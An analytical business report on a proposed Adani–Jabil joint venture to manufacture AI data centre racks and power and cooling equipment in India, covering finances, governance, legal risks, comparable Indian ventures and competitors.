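Vertical integration means one group owns several successive stages of supply. A tenant in an Adani data centre can already run its computers on electricity from an Adani solar farm, delivered over Adani transmission lines. The venture would add the equipment in between. According to IANS, Gautam Adani said in October that the aim was to move "from powering and hosting AI infrastructure to engineering and manufacturing" it.

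Electricity is the group's strongest asset here. Adani Green Energy is building a 30 GW renewable project at Khavda, in the Gujarat desert, and more than 10 GW of it was running by February 2026, according to Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). Solar panels and wind turbines produce perhaps a quarter to a third of their maximum on average, so 10 GW of capacity yields an average of about 3 GW, and other buyers have contracts for much of that. The group plans to spend another $55 billion on renewables, including batteries. This electricity matters far more to data centres than to a rack factory, which might need a few tens of megawatts.

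Adani's ports would help with transformers and switchgear, which travel by sea, but AI racks are more likely to go by air. The group also has industrial land beside its port at Mundra, in Gujarat, though the partners have not named a site. It has some factory experience too, since an Adani Enterprises subsidiary makes solar modules and wind turbines.

A group that owns every stage can schedule the factory, the grid connection and the data centre together. But if demand for Indian data centres fell, Adani would have empty buildings, unsold electricity and an idle factory at the same time. A factory with a guaranteed buyer also has less reason to keep its costs down.

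### The $100 billion commitment

Adani Group announced on 17 February 2026 that it would invest $100 billion by 2035 in data centres running on renewable power. It wants to expand from 2 GW to 5 GW. It expected its spending to "catalyse" another $150 billion from server manufacturing, electrical equipment, cloud services and supporting industries, for a total of $250 billion.

In February, Adani also announced plans similar to the Jabil venture. It said it would co-invest in Indian factories making transformers, power electronics and industrial cooling equipment, but not whether that money would come out of the $100 billion. Server manufacturing was part of the extra $150 billion, so the group may have expected at the time that other companies would pay for it.

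Adani's $100 billion for 5 GW works out to $20 billion per gigawatt, about half the $39.5 billion Bernstein estimates for a data centre full of Vera Rubin racks. Bernstein's figure includes $12.7 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Adani intends to pay for the sites and some of the energy supply, and to leave most of the computers to its tenants. It will probably own some computers, because it promised to reserve GPU capacity for Indian start-ups and researchers. At Bernstein's prices, 5 GW of sites would cost $63.5 billion. The remaining $36.5 billion would buy about 1.4 GW of racks if Adani spent none of it on energy supply.

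Adani Enterprises sent its announcement of the "commitment" to the stock exchanges as a media release, as it did with the Jabil plan in June, and the release does not bind anyone to spend the money. The commitment implies spending roughly $10 billion a year. The whole group earned about that much before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the year to March 2025, and it also has airports, ports and power stations to build. Most of the money would have to come from lenders, partners and tenants.

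### What AdaniConneX has built

The group's data centre company is AdaniConneX, a 50:50 joint venture that Adani Enterprises formed in 2021 with EdgeConneX, an American data centre operator owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT. EdgeConneX brought experience in designing and running data centres for hyperscalers, and Adani brought land, power and construction.

In February, Adani Enterprises referred to AdaniConneX's "existing 2 GW national data centre". The Press Information Bureau put India's total data centre capacity at about 1.28 GW that month, so the 2 GW figure must include sites under construction or planned. In 2025, AdaniConneX had only tens of megawatts running, in Chennai, Noida and Hyderabad, and customers had contracted for roughly 200 MW.

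The Google project in Visakhapatnam is much larger. Jugeshinder Singh, the group's chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that it could mean up to $5 billion of investment for AdaniConneX. The February release also mentioned campuses for Microsoft in Hyderabad and Pune, and a second data centre for the Indian online retailer Flipkart. It called these "partnerships" and gave no contracted megawatts for any of them.

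### Would Adani be the first customer?

The companies came close to saying so in June, when they listed Adani's "rapidly expanding domestic data center operations" among the things it would bring to the alliance, according to India Gazette's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil target a strategic alliance to build AI Data Centre*. They have not announced an order or a minimum purchase commitment from AdaniConneX.

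Adani would be a natural buyer of power and cooling equipment, because data centre owners choose this equipment for their own buildings. Expanding from 2 GW to 5 GW would require about $15 billion of it at Bernstein's prices. If the venture started deliveries in 2028 and won all of that business, it would sell Adani nearly $2 billion of equipment a year until 2035, a comfortable start for a new manufacturer.

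AI racks are different because Google and Microsoft decide what goes into the halls they rent and who builds it. Even if Adani could choose the racks for every hall, adding 3 GW over eight years would take less than 0.4 GW of racks a year, about a fifth of the output of a factory making 2 GW a year. If most of the 2 GW counted as existing is also unbuilt, that share could approach a third.

EdgeConneX owns half of AdaniConneX and has no reason to let it overpay an Adani affiliate, so the Adani–Jabil venture would probably have to compete for AdaniConneX's orders on price and quality. Joint ownership also removes most of Adani's reason to ask the factory for a discount. If AdaniConneX got $100 million off, Adani would lose $50 million as half-owner of the factory and gain $50 million as half-owner of the data centres. The discount would move $50 million from Jabil to EdgeConneX. Adani would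 gain overall only from discounts to data centres in which it owned more than half.

Adani's ownership has a drawback because other Indian data centre companies compete with Adani for the same tenants. A supplier learns how big a new site is, where it is and when it will open from an order for transformers and cooling units. A rival would also worry that Adani's sites would get their equipment first in a shortage. It might therefore buy from an independent manufacturer, even at a slightly higher price.

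Companies buy from competitors when the product is good enough. Apple buys screens from Samsung, and Netflix runs on Amazon's cloud while competing with Amazon for viewers. The venture could reassure customers by putting Jabil in charge of sales, keeping order details from Adani's data centre staff and agreeing to contractual penalties for late delivery. Hyperscalers, which are more Adani's tenants than its rivals, should be less worried than colocation providers.

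So the problem is mostly limited to power and cooling equipment for colocation providers, but that is also where the venture's offer of a single supplier is most convincing. Adani's own orders are probably worth more to a new factory than the orders it would lose. That could change after a few years, once the factory needs to sell much more than Adani can buy.

### Jabil's AI business

Jabil's AI-related revenue was $9 billion in fiscal 2025. In June, Dastoor expected about $13.6 billion for fiscal 2026, up 51%, according to LSEG. The final figure was probably higher, because Jabil's total revenue for the last quarter was $10.62 billion, about $1 billion above the midpoint of its June forecast. If all of that difference came from AI, AI revenue would have reached $14.6 billion for the year.

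Dastoor also expected AI revenue to grow at a similar rate in fiscal 2027. That would take it above $20 billion, or around 46% of the company's forecast revenue. Jabil's AI total includes network switches, optical equipment and machines for testing AI chips, as well as data centre racks.

Four customers each bring Jabil more than $1 billion of AI revenue a year, according to StockStory's *JBL Q3 Deep Dive* (2026). Jabil does not name its hyperscalers on earnings calls, but in December 2024 it gave Amazon the right to buy Jabil shares as Amazon's purchases from Jabil grew. The hyperscaler that Jabil won in the spring of 2026 should spend only a couple of hundred million dollars in fiscal 2027. Unless Jabil has won another hyperscaler since then, at least two of the four are therefore not hyperscalers, and may be in networking or chip testing.

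Dastoor tries to win one kind of work from a hyperscaler, do it well and then offer the rest. Jabil won its second hyperscaler this way and hopes to do the same with the third. The venture could benefit if one of them wanted racks from India, and Adani would find these relationships the hardest of Jabil's contributions to replace.

But Jabil would have a reason to keep such orders for itself, because it would earn all the profit on a switch or server made at its own plant near Pune and only half the profit on one made by the venture. A definitive agreement would need to settle which products and customers belong to the venture and whether Jabil could keep expanding alone in India. Adani has not said that it asked for a limit on Jabil's separate expansion.

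Jabil's margins depend on which costs are counted. The company prefers "core" operating income, which excludes restructuring, share-based pay, the write-down of acquired assets and some other items. In the nine months to May 2026, every $100 of sales produced $5.50 of core operating income, $4.35 of operating income under standard American accounting rules and $2.54 of net profit, based on Jabil's published figures. The gap between core and standard operating income was similar in fiscal 2025, when they were $1.6 billion and $1.2 billion respectively, according to EMSNow.

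Dastoor expects a core margin above 6% in fiscal 2027. Jabil's shares fell about 9%, from $319.09 to $289.21, after the September forecasts, even though revenue and profit both beat analysts' estimates. StockStory attributed the fall to doubts about whether such rapid growth could last.

### Fitting gigawatts into 2% of revenue

Jabil tells investors that it is asset-light, meaning it needs little capital spending relative to its revenue. It expects to spend 1.5% to 2% of revenue on buildings and machines. In June, an analyst from the investment bank Stifel asked how that fit with a multi-gigawatt build, which "sounds pretty capital intensive", and whether Jabil was planning a joint venture or expected its partner to provide the money.

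Dastoor had no structure to describe yet, but said he was still comfortable with the range because the venture would do the same sort of manufacturing as the rest of Jabil. Gregory Hebard, the finance chief, expected to stay within it in fiscal 2027 while adding 10% to the company's floor space, though he said this was not yet formal guidance. StockStory's account of the September results repeats that the asset-light model should limit spending but gives no percentage, so the June range remains the best guide.

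Between 1.5% and 2% of the forecast revenue of $44.5 billion is about $670 million to $890 million. That has to pay for the whole company, including the plants in North Carolina and Memphis and a healthcare factory in Croatia.

Jabil's record partly supports Dastoor. The company spent $382 million on property and equipment in the nine months to May, or 1.5% of revenue, while revenue grew 18%. After subtracting what it received from selling property and equipment, it spent 1.1% of revenue.

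The North Carolina plant gives a rough idea of what the Indian factories might cost. Jabil planned in 2025 to invest about $500 million there, and Dastoor expects sales of about $3 billion a year by the third year, which works out to about 17 cents of investment per dollar of annual sales. The equipment that the Indian venture could make itself is worth $6.4 billion to $7.7 billion per gigawatt. At the same ratio, factories able to equip 2 GW a year would cost $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion.

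Jabil's half would be $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion, or around $400 million a year over three years, roughly half of the company's total expected spending. Construction is cheaper in India, and a first phase that made only racks would cost far less, perhaps $230 million to $450 million for each gigawatt of yearly output. But a full multi-gigawatt plant would be hard to fit inside the range if Jabil bought its half of the buildings and machines directly.

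Jabil could probably put $1 billion into the Indian company and still report capital spending of 1.5% to 2%. When a company puts cash into a joint venture it does not control, its accounts record an investment, separate from capital spending. Jabil's adjusted free cash flow would not fall either, because Jabil calculates it by subtracting only net capital spending from operating cash flow. Jabil already accounts for acquisitions separately in this way, and it spent $852 million on them in the same nine months, more than twice its capital spending.

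| Who provides the money | Would it count as Jabil's capital spending? | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jabil buys machines and leases them to the venture | Yes | Jabil |
| Each partner puts in cash | No, Jabil would record an investment | Both partners |
| The venture borrows | No, unless Jabil controls the venture | Lenders, and any partner that guarantees the loan |
| Adani builds the factory and rents it to the venture | No | Adani, and the venture if it signs a long lease |
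| Customers pay in advance or supply the chips | No | Customers |

The percentage Dastoor defended is therefore a poor measure of how much Jabil would risk. Investors would learn more from the cash each partner promised to put in and any loans it guaranteed.

Jabil could pay its half of even the larger estimate by buying back fewer of its own shares for two years. It had spent $891 million on buybacks in nine months, and at the end of May it had $1.4 billion of cash and $3.4 billion of debt.

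Inventory could tie up as much money as the factories. The processors, memory, storage and networking for 1 GW of Rubin racks cost $24.7 billion. If the venture bought that much in a year and its customers paid an average of 30 days after it paid its suppliers, it would need about $2 billion to cover the gap.

Jabil manages this by paying suppliers slowly and taking deposits from customers. In May it owed suppliers $11.9 billion, more than its inventory and its customers' unpaid bills combined. A newly formed Indian company would not get such generous credit without guarantees from its parent companies. Consignment, where customers buy the chips themselves, would remove most of the problem, which is a good reason to expect the partners to prefer it.

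### Sharing the profit

In a 50:50 venture, the partners normally put in equal amounts of money and split the profit equally. Either can contribute land, machines or technology in place of cash, but they have to agree on the value. That could be difficult here, because Adani would want a high value put on its land and Jabil on its know-how.

If the venture sold $10 billion of equipment a year at a 6% operating margin, it would make $600 million before interest and tax, or $300 million for each partner. If it had borrowed $1.5 billion at 9%, it would pay $135 million in interest and, at a rate of about 25%, another $116 million in tax. Each partner's share would then be about $174 million. For Jabil, that equals a sixth of its fiscal 2026 earnings, or roughly $1.60 a share.

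The 6% margin is realistic only if most of the $10 billion is for the venture's own work. On a complete Rubin rack, which Bernstein prices at $7.52 million, a 6% margin would be about $451,000. The venture's own work on the rack is worth only about $394,000, including costs, and no customer would pay the manufacturer a profit larger than the value of its work. If most of the $10 billion were for chips bought for resale, the partners' profit would be a small fraction of $600 million.

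As an equal partner, Jabil would probably report its $174 million share of the profit but none of the $10 billion in sales. Accountants call this the equity method, and Adani Enterprises already uses it for AdaniConneX.

Under American rules, Jabil would have to include all the venture's sales, even without voting control, if contracts gave it power over the most important decisions and a large share of the gains or losses. Jabil could also sign the customer itself, buy finished racks from the venture and resell them, in which case it would usually report the sale. It could also charge the venture for components, engineering or the use of its designs. These fees would give Jabil more than half of the total benefit, and Adani would want a say in setting them.

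### Sharing control

Partners with equal shares usually appoint the same number of directors and list the decisions that need both sides' consent, such as the budget, large loans, new factories and the venture's contracts with either partner. They often divide the senior jobs. For example, Jabil might choose the head of operations and Adani the finance chief.

When the directors cannot agree, the contract typically sends the dispute first to the two parents' chief executives, then to a mediator or, for a technical question such as a machine's value, an independent expert. Meanwhile the factory often runs on the previous year's budget, which would be awkward in a business where Bernstein's estimate for one rack fell 17% in four months.

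As a last resort, one partner could buy the other out. The partners could agree on a clause that lets either side name a price at which the other must buy or sell, but Indian foreign exchange rules would complicate it. A foreign shareholder generally cannot sell to an Indian one for more than fair value or buy from one for less, and an exit clause cannot guarantee the foreign shareholder a return. An independent valuation would therefore limit the price that either partner could name.

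Both partners would find it hard to carry on alone. Adani would need a licence for the designs and another way to reach hyperscalers, and Jabil might still depend on Adani for its factory's land and electricity. Both therefore have some reason to settle disputes early, but each could also do the other a good deal of harm, so the supply and licence contracts would need to remain in force if the partnership ended.

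### Adani Enterprises' debt

The Indian rating agency ICRA rates Adani Enterprises' long-term debt AA- with a stable outlook. This is the lowest step in its second-highest category and indicates a high degree of safety. ICRA compares borrowers within India, so the rating is not equivalent to an AA- from an international agency. The figures below come from ICRA's *Adani Enterprises Limited* (2026) and cover fiscal years ending in March. Operating profit here means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

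| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, ₹ crore | 96,454 | 97,974 | 100,469 |
| Operating profit margin | 12.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Debt as a multiple of operating profit | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Operating profit as a multiple of interest | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Liabilities as a multiple of net worth | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

These ratios imply that debt grew more than 60% in two years, from about ₹65,000 crore to ₹106,000 crore (roughly $11 billion), while operating profit rose about 18%. Debt grew faster partly because Adani Enterprises borrows to build airports, roads and factories several years before they earn much. Liabilities fell relative to net worth because shareholders' funds grew too, helped by a share sale of up to ₹24,930 crore launched in November 2025.

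Lenders do not seem alarmed. Adani Enterprises paid up to 9.90% on five-year bonds in September 2024, 9.30% in July 2025 and 8.90% in January 2026. The central bank cut its main rate by 1.25 percentage points over the same period, so the fall in Adani's rates does not show that lenders have grown more confident in the company, but it also gives no sign that they are avoiding its debt.

The company had ₹13,964 crore (about $1.5 billion) of cash and other available funds in March 2026. If the venture borrowed 60% of the cost of a 2 GW factory, Adani's half of the rest would be $430 million to $510 million, about a third of those funds and probably spread over several years. The company could afford this, but the greater danger is that the venture would compete for money with the $100 billion data centre plan and everything else the group is building, and that Adani would be slow to put in more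 if the factory needed it.

### Legal proceedings

On 14 May 2026, Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million to settle civil claims by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions. The maximum penalty was $384.2 million. The company did not admit fault but promised stronger controls with oversight by senior managers. The case probably concerned Iranian petroleum gas. In June 2025, the group had denied deliberately evading sanctions after press reports that American prosecutors were investigating whether its companies had imported gas from Iran.

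ICRA did not change its rating. It noted that the company had paid partly with loans from its controlling shareholders and expected no similar liabilities in the near to medium term. The payment was affordable but not trivial, at nearly a fifth of the funds Adani Enterprises had available in March.

The more serious American allegations are against individuals. In November 2024, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Gautam Adani, his nephew Sagar Adani and several others over an alleged plan to pay more than $250 million in bribes to Indian officials for solar power contracts. Prosecutors accused the Adanis of defrauding American investors by hiding the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a related civil case. The group called the allegations baseless and said it would pursue every legal remedy. Neither the prosecutors nor the SEC charged Adani Enterprises.

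Neither case had reached a verdict or a settlement at the end of January 2026, when the Adanis' American lawyers agreed to accept the SEC's court papers. That may well have changed since, because cases like these can end abruptly through a settlement or dismissal.

In January 2023, the American short seller Hindenburg Research, which profits when share prices fall, accused the Adani group of manipulating its shares and hiding dealings between related companies. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, investigated. In September 2025, it dismissed two sets of allegations about hidden related-party loans, including some that involved Adani Enterprises. Gautam Adani said the decision confirmed that Hindenburg's claims were baseless. SEBI's orders that month did not cover everything it had been investigating.

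For Jabil, the bribery allegations matter even if no court upholds them. A new factory needs land, permits and a grid connection, all of which involve officials. The American law against foreign bribery makes a company liable for payments that it authorises or knowingly allows through a partner. It also requires a listed company that holds 50% or less of a business to try in good faith to get that business to adopt proper accounting controls. Jabil would therefore want the right to audit the venture's books, a veto over the use of agents who deal with officials, and a way to leave if its partner were convicted or came under sanctions.

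## Comparable ventures and competitors in India

Since 2022, Indian conglomerates have announced several large technology factories with foreign manufacturers. Some of the plans collapsed before construction began, while other factories are now shipping products. The table covers five of the best documented. It gives planned investment, because actual spending is harder to establish.

| Venture | Announced | Binding agreement | First output | Planned investment | Status |
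|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vedanta and Foxconn, chips and displays | February 2022 | None disclosed | None | $19.5 billion | Foxconn left in July 2023 |
| Reliance and Sanmina, electronics | March 2022 | March 2022 | Factory already running | Up to ₹1,670 crore (just over $200 million) | In production |
| Tata and PSMC, chips | February 2024 | September 2024 | Expected mid-2028 | $10.7 billion | Under construction |
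| CG Power, Renesas and Stars, chip packaging | February 2024 | Early 2024 | Pilot line August 2025, commercial July 2026 | ₹7,600 crore ($870 million) | In production |
| Adani and Tower, chips | September 2024 | None disclosed | None | $10 billion | Paused in 2025 |

The five cases selected here offer some evidence of why such ventures stop or survive, but they cannot be used to estimate a success rate. The press covers huge projects and dramatic failures more than ordinary ones, and four of the five cases are in the chip industry, which is riskier than assembling racks.

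### Vedanta and Foxconn

Vedanta, an Indian metals and oil group, and Foxconn signed a memorandum in February 2022 to make chips and display panels. They chose Gujarat as the site. Foxconn withdrew on 10 July 2023 without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Foxconn drops $19.5 billion Vedanta chip plans in blow to India* (2023). Foxconn later said that the project "was not moving fast enough" and that there were "challenging gaps" the partners could not overcome, according to a statement quoted in B360's *Chip maker Foxconn exits a semiconductor joint venture*.

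The venture's biggest weakness was probably its lack of chipmaking technology. Foxconn assembled electronics and Vedanta ran mines and smelters, so they needed a third company to license them a chipmaking process. They struggled to find one, according to a Times of India report cited by Quartz.

By then Foxconn and Vedanta had formed a joint company that carried Foxconn's name. Jani (2023) reported in *Dealbreaker* that Foxconn left the company to Vedanta and began removing its name from it. Forming a joint company, which Adani and Jabil have yet to do, therefore did little to hold the partners together. Foxconn and Vedanta had not built a factory, so they can have spent only a small part of the $19.5 billion.

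Jani also mentions that SEBI fined Vedanta ₹30 lakh, about $37,000, over a press release that made the listed company look like Foxconn's partner, when the partner was Vedanta's parent company. Adani's June announcement was similarly unclear about which Adani company would take part, although the October memorandum made this clear.

The other two groups that applied for Indian chip subsidies in 2022 also stalled. Each had a $3 billion plan, according to The National (2023). IGSS Ventures of Singapore wanted to resubmit its application, and a consortium called ISMC was stuck because Intel was buying its technology partner, the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor.

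Foxconn later returned to India's chip industry with a smaller project and a different partner, the technology group HCL. In early 2026, they laid the foundation stone of a plant costing over ₹3,700 crore (about $400 million), according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026).

### Adani and Tower

Intel abandoned its purchase of Tower in August 2023, and a year later Tower had a new Indian partner, Adani Group. The state of Maharashtra approved their $10 billion chip plant in September 2024. By spring 2025, Adani had paused its talks with Tower.

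Adani paused talks with Israel's Tower about a $10 billion chip project in India because its own evaluation found too much uncertainty about demand, especially in India, according to The Business Standard's *Adani pauses talks with Israel's Tower for $10 billion India chip foray*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Singh's *Adani Group puts on hold $10 bn chip deal* gives limited investment by Tower as another reason. The project still appears to be on hold.

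This failure is the most relevant because Adani was the partner that stopped. Adani had a state government's approval and a partner that already knew how to make chips, but still decided that the project did not make commercial sense. It could do the same with Jabil, since neither company has published a customer order.

The Jabil plan does better on both of Adani's reported objections. Jabil would own half of the venture and presumably pay for half, and Adani's data centres could buy some of the output. But Indian demand for AI racks is also uncertain, and a factory making 2 GW a year could not rely on that demand alone.

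### The chip plants that went ahead

Tata Electronics broke ground on its chip plant at Dholera, in Gujarat, on 13 March 2024. At the ceremony, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first chip would be out in December 2026, according to PTI's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). He now expects commercial production in mid-2028, according to TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026).

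The plant will also start with older technology than many expected. The nanometre (nm) figure in a chip process's name is a rough label for its generation, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Tata Sons, the group's holding company, had described 28 nm as the starting point, but Bloomberg's sources said early production would rely mainly on 90 nm. Tata Electronics said it had always planned to begin with 55 nm and 90 nm.

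Even so, Dholera has got much further than Vedanta's plan. Tata owns the plant and pays the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for its technology, so the project does not depend on a partner investing. The central government agreed in 2021 to fund up to half the cost of approved chip projects, including Dholera, according to Outlook Business.

Tata Electronics' chip plant at Dholera is attracting suppliers and customers. Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹700 crore in a materials plant at Dholera, and the chip company Nexperia is preparing to have some of its power-switching chips made at the Tata plant, according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). The Tata plant was in "advanced stages of construction" on 3 December.

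CG Semi packages and tests chips made elsewhere. CG Power, an Indian maker of electrical equipment, owns 92.3% of the company, and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas and Thailand's Stars Microelectronics own the rest. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated its commercial production at Sanand, in Gujarat, on 4 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*).

CG Semi's plant began "commercial production" at less than 4% of its planned capacity. Stan gives an initial output of 200 million chips a year, or about 550,000 a day. The pilot line that opened in August 2025 could already make 500,000 a day, and the company eventually aims to make 15 million, according to Outlook Business' *India's first chip to come out from CG Semi's pilot line*. If Adani and Jabil open a "multi-gigawatt" factory, its first-year output could be a similarly small fraction of that capacity.

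The American memory maker Micron was also late with its own packaging plant at Sanand. Vaishnaw promised the plant's first chip by December 2024, but production began in early 2026. Micron and CG Semi each took roughly two and a half years from groundbreaking to commercial production. At that pace, a rack factory that broke ground in January 2027 would open in mid-2029, after the end of Jabil's fiscal 2028.

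### Reliance and Sanmina

The closest match to the Adani–Jabil plan is an electronics venture between Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, and Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer. It has attracted much less attention than the chip plants. The companies signed the agreement in March 2022 (Sanmina, 2022) and closed the deal seven months later.

Reliance took 50.1% of Sanmina's existing Indian company, mainly by investing up to ₹1,670 crore in new shares, and Sanmina kept 49.9%, according to Outlook Business' *Reliance Completes Joint Venture Transaction With US-Listed Sanmina Manufacturing*. Sanmina's managers in Chennai continued to run the company. Evertiq reported that the venture kept Sanmina's customers and its 100-acre campus, and listed hyperscale data centres among its target markets.

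The Sanmina–Reliance venture also seems to make money. Sanmina's accounts, reproduced by edgar.tools, show no profit belonging to outside shareholders of its subsidiaries in the two years before the deal, then $18 million, $15 million and $20 million in fiscal 2023 to 2025. The accounts don't show whether these amounts came from India, but the timing matches the deal. If they are all Reliance's 50.1% share of the venture's profit, the venture earned about $30 million to $40 million a year.

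Those entries suggest that Sanmina counts the Indian company as a subsidiary although it owns slightly less than half of it. Jabil could do the same with its own venture if the definitive agreement let it run the factory in a similar way. The cost of the buildings and machines would then count towards the capital spending that Jabil expects to keep within 2% of revenue.

Tata started making phones in a similar way. In 2023 it bought an iPhone factory near Bengaluru from the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron. The factory already had trained workers and orders from Apple.

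### Why racks are easier than chips

A chip plant prints circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin a batch. Only a few companies have a commercially proven process, and fewer will license it. A rack factory buys finished chips and connects them. This work also takes skill, especially for liquid cooling, but Jabil already has that expertise.

The Dholera plant will cost $10.7 billion, at least four times the rough estimate for factories that could equip 2 GW of data centres a year. Chip packaging is closer in cost to rack assembly, but it needs cleanrooms, and its customers spend months testing samples.

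Contract manufacturers that make other products can also move into servers. The Daily Brief's *From iPhones to AI servers* describes how Foxconn, best known for assembling phones, built an AI server business large enough that OpenAI chose it as a partner for data centre hardware.

Server assembly can start quickly in India. In July 2023 the American server company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) announced that it would make servers at Manesar, near Delhi, with the Indian manufacturer VVDN Technologies. By April 2024, nine months later, the plant was "operational at full scale", according to HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise achieves milestone in India* (2024). Those were ordinary servers, which need far less power and cooling for testing than liquid-cooled racks, but nine months is still much shorter than the four years or more that Tata expects to need for chips.

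The Vedanta case is therefore a poor guide to whether Jabil can build the product. Negotiations could still be slow, as they were for Foxconn and Vedanta, which spent 17 months on their plan before Foxconn left. For a rack factory, selling the output is harder than making it. Only a few companies buy AI racks by the gigawatt, and they already have suppliers, whereas a chip plant with a working process can offer it to hundreds of customers.

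### What the surviving ventures had

Adani and Jabil have the technology that Vedanta and Foxconn lacked. They also have a possible first customer within the group, Adani's data centre business, although it has not announced an order. CG Semi and Dholera had to look for a first customer outside their groups.

The Adani–Jabil venture lacks a running factory. Tata's phone business and Reliance both began with buildings, workers and customers, so they had income from the start. Jabil could give the venture a similar start by contributing its plant near Pune, but it would then have to share the plant's profits, which it now keeps.

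One company clearly controls each of the surviving chip ventures. Tata owns all of Dholera and CG Power owns nearly all of CG Semi, so neither needs a partner's approval to spend more when a project runs late. Reliance and Sanmina split ownership of their venture almost equally but left daily management to one side. Equal control can work, as it has at AdaniConneX, a 50:50 venture since 2021, but Adani and Jabil would need a similarly clear division of duties.

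The chip plants also had public money to absorb part of the risk. India's main server subsidy is closed to new applicants, so a rack factory would have to rely much more on its owners, lenders and customers.

### Who already makes AI servers

No company in the table below has stated its Indian capacity in gigawatts, and most make servers that a customer installs in ordinary racks.

| Maker | Site | Main products | Customers | Position in late 2026 |
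|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netweb | Faridabad, near Delhi | AI servers with NVIDIA and AMD processors | Indian government programme, research bodies and companies | In production |
| HPE and VVDN | Manesar, near Delhi | General-purpose servers, with some AI servers | Indian businesses and organisations | In production since 2024 |
| Reliance and Sanmina | Chennai | Communications, cloud, medical and defence electronics | Sanmina's existing customers and Indian companies | In production |
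| Lenovo | Puducherry | AI servers with one or two CPUs | Indian and foreign buyers | Announced in 2024 |
| Foxconn | Tamil Nadu | AI servers | Not named | Reported plan |
| Adani and Jabil | Not named | Liquid-cooled AI racks, power and cooling equipment | Not named | Non-binding memorandum |

Netweb has the strongest position among Indian-owned companies. It won an order worth ₹1,734 crore, about $180 million, for servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, according to The Machine Maker's *Netweb Technologies Wins ₹1,734 Crore Deal to Strengthen India's Sovereign AI Infrastructure*. The servers are for the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to expand the country's AI computing, and Netweb was due to finish delivering them by September 2026.

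The order is large for an Indian company but small compared with the Adani–Jabil plan. In 2024, analysts put the price of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at $3 million. At that price, $180 million would buy 60 racks, which would draw about 8 MW. A factory making 2 GW of equipment a year would produce that much in a day and a half.

Netweb can pay for its growth. Its profit in the quarter to June 2026 was ₹85.32 crore (about $9 million), nearly triple that of a year earlier, and it has raised money by selling shares to institutional investors, as Geojit reported. It makes its servers at a single plant in Faridabad, according to DIGITIMES. Netweb would be a serious rival to Adani and Jabil for government orders, where its Indian ownership and design work help, but a much weaker one for orders from hyperscalers.

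HPE expected the Manesar plant to make $1 billion of servers in its first five years, according to ITPro's *HPE plans to spend $1 billion on high-volume servers in India*. That averages $200 million a year, the price of about 27 Vera Rubin racks. Sify reported that VVDN has since moved into networking and other data centre hardware. VVDN could therefore compete for simpler parts of the venture's work.

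Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, said in September 2024 that it would make 50,000 AI servers a year in India. It designs the servers in Bengaluru and does the final assembly in Puducherry, according to IBEF. If each server drew 1 to 2 kW, a year's output would need 50 to 100 MW of power. Lenovo is in the government's server subsidy scheme and intends to sell abroad as well as in India, as Taipei Times (2024) also reported.

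Foxconn would be the most serious competitor because it already builds AI servers for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA elsewhere. According to Firstpost, the Economic Times reported in 2024 that Foxconn would start making them at its existing factories in Tamil Nadu. The state's industry minister later announced a further ₹15,000 crore (about $1.7 billion) of Foxconn investment, including "AI-led advanced tech operations", Outlook Business reported. Both the server production and the new investment are still plans.

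In February, Supermicro was looking for a way to manufacture in India, according to Asianet Newsable's *Supermicro eyes 'Make in India' for manufacturing amid AI boom in India* (2026). Vaishnaw told a business conference that Google is "seriously" considering making AI servers there too. News Stop's *Google Mulling Manufacturing AI Servers In India* (2026) notes that Google relies on Foxconn and another Taiwanese company, Quanta, to assemble its machines. If Google asked them to build in India, they could take the customer that Adani is probably best placed to reach, since Adani and Google are already partners in Visakhapatnam. Google could also give some of the work to Jabil, especially if it wanted another supplier.

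Reliance and Sanmina may be both the closest competitor to the Adani–Jabil plan and its closest precedent. In 2025 Sanmina bought the factories of ZT Systems, an American company that builds AI racks for hyperscalers. Reliance is developing large AI data centres at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Together they have the rack manufacturing and data centres that Adani and Jabil hope to combine, and they already have a joint company. If Sanmina brought ZT's rack work to Chennai, it could start several years ahead of Adani and Jabil.

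All of these companies sell into a small but fast-growing market. Nadimpalli (2026), in *India's Enterprise Infrastructure Market Surges 30% YoY*, reported for the research firm IDC that India's enterprise infrastructure market reached $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 30% from a year earlier. Part of that growth came from higher prices. At that rate, the market is worth $6.7 billion a year, including spending by hyperscalers and cloud companies. Complete Rubin racks totalling 2 GW would cost eight to ten times that annual amount at Bernstein's prices.

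### Who already makes power and cooling equipment

Many more companies compete in transformers, switchgear and cooling systems. India has made electrical equipment for its own grid for decades, and foreign suppliers have large factories there.

| Maker | Some Indian sites | Products that overlap with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | Bengaluru, Hyderabad | Switchgear, power distribution, cooling |
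| Siemens | Kalwa, Goa | Switchgear |
| ABB | Nashik | Switchgear |
| Hitachi Energy | Vadodara | Transformers |
| CG Power | Bhopal, Malanpur | Transformers, switchgear |
| Vertiv | Pune, Ambernath | Cooling, power distribution |
| Delta Electronics | Krishnagiri | Power supplies, power equipment |

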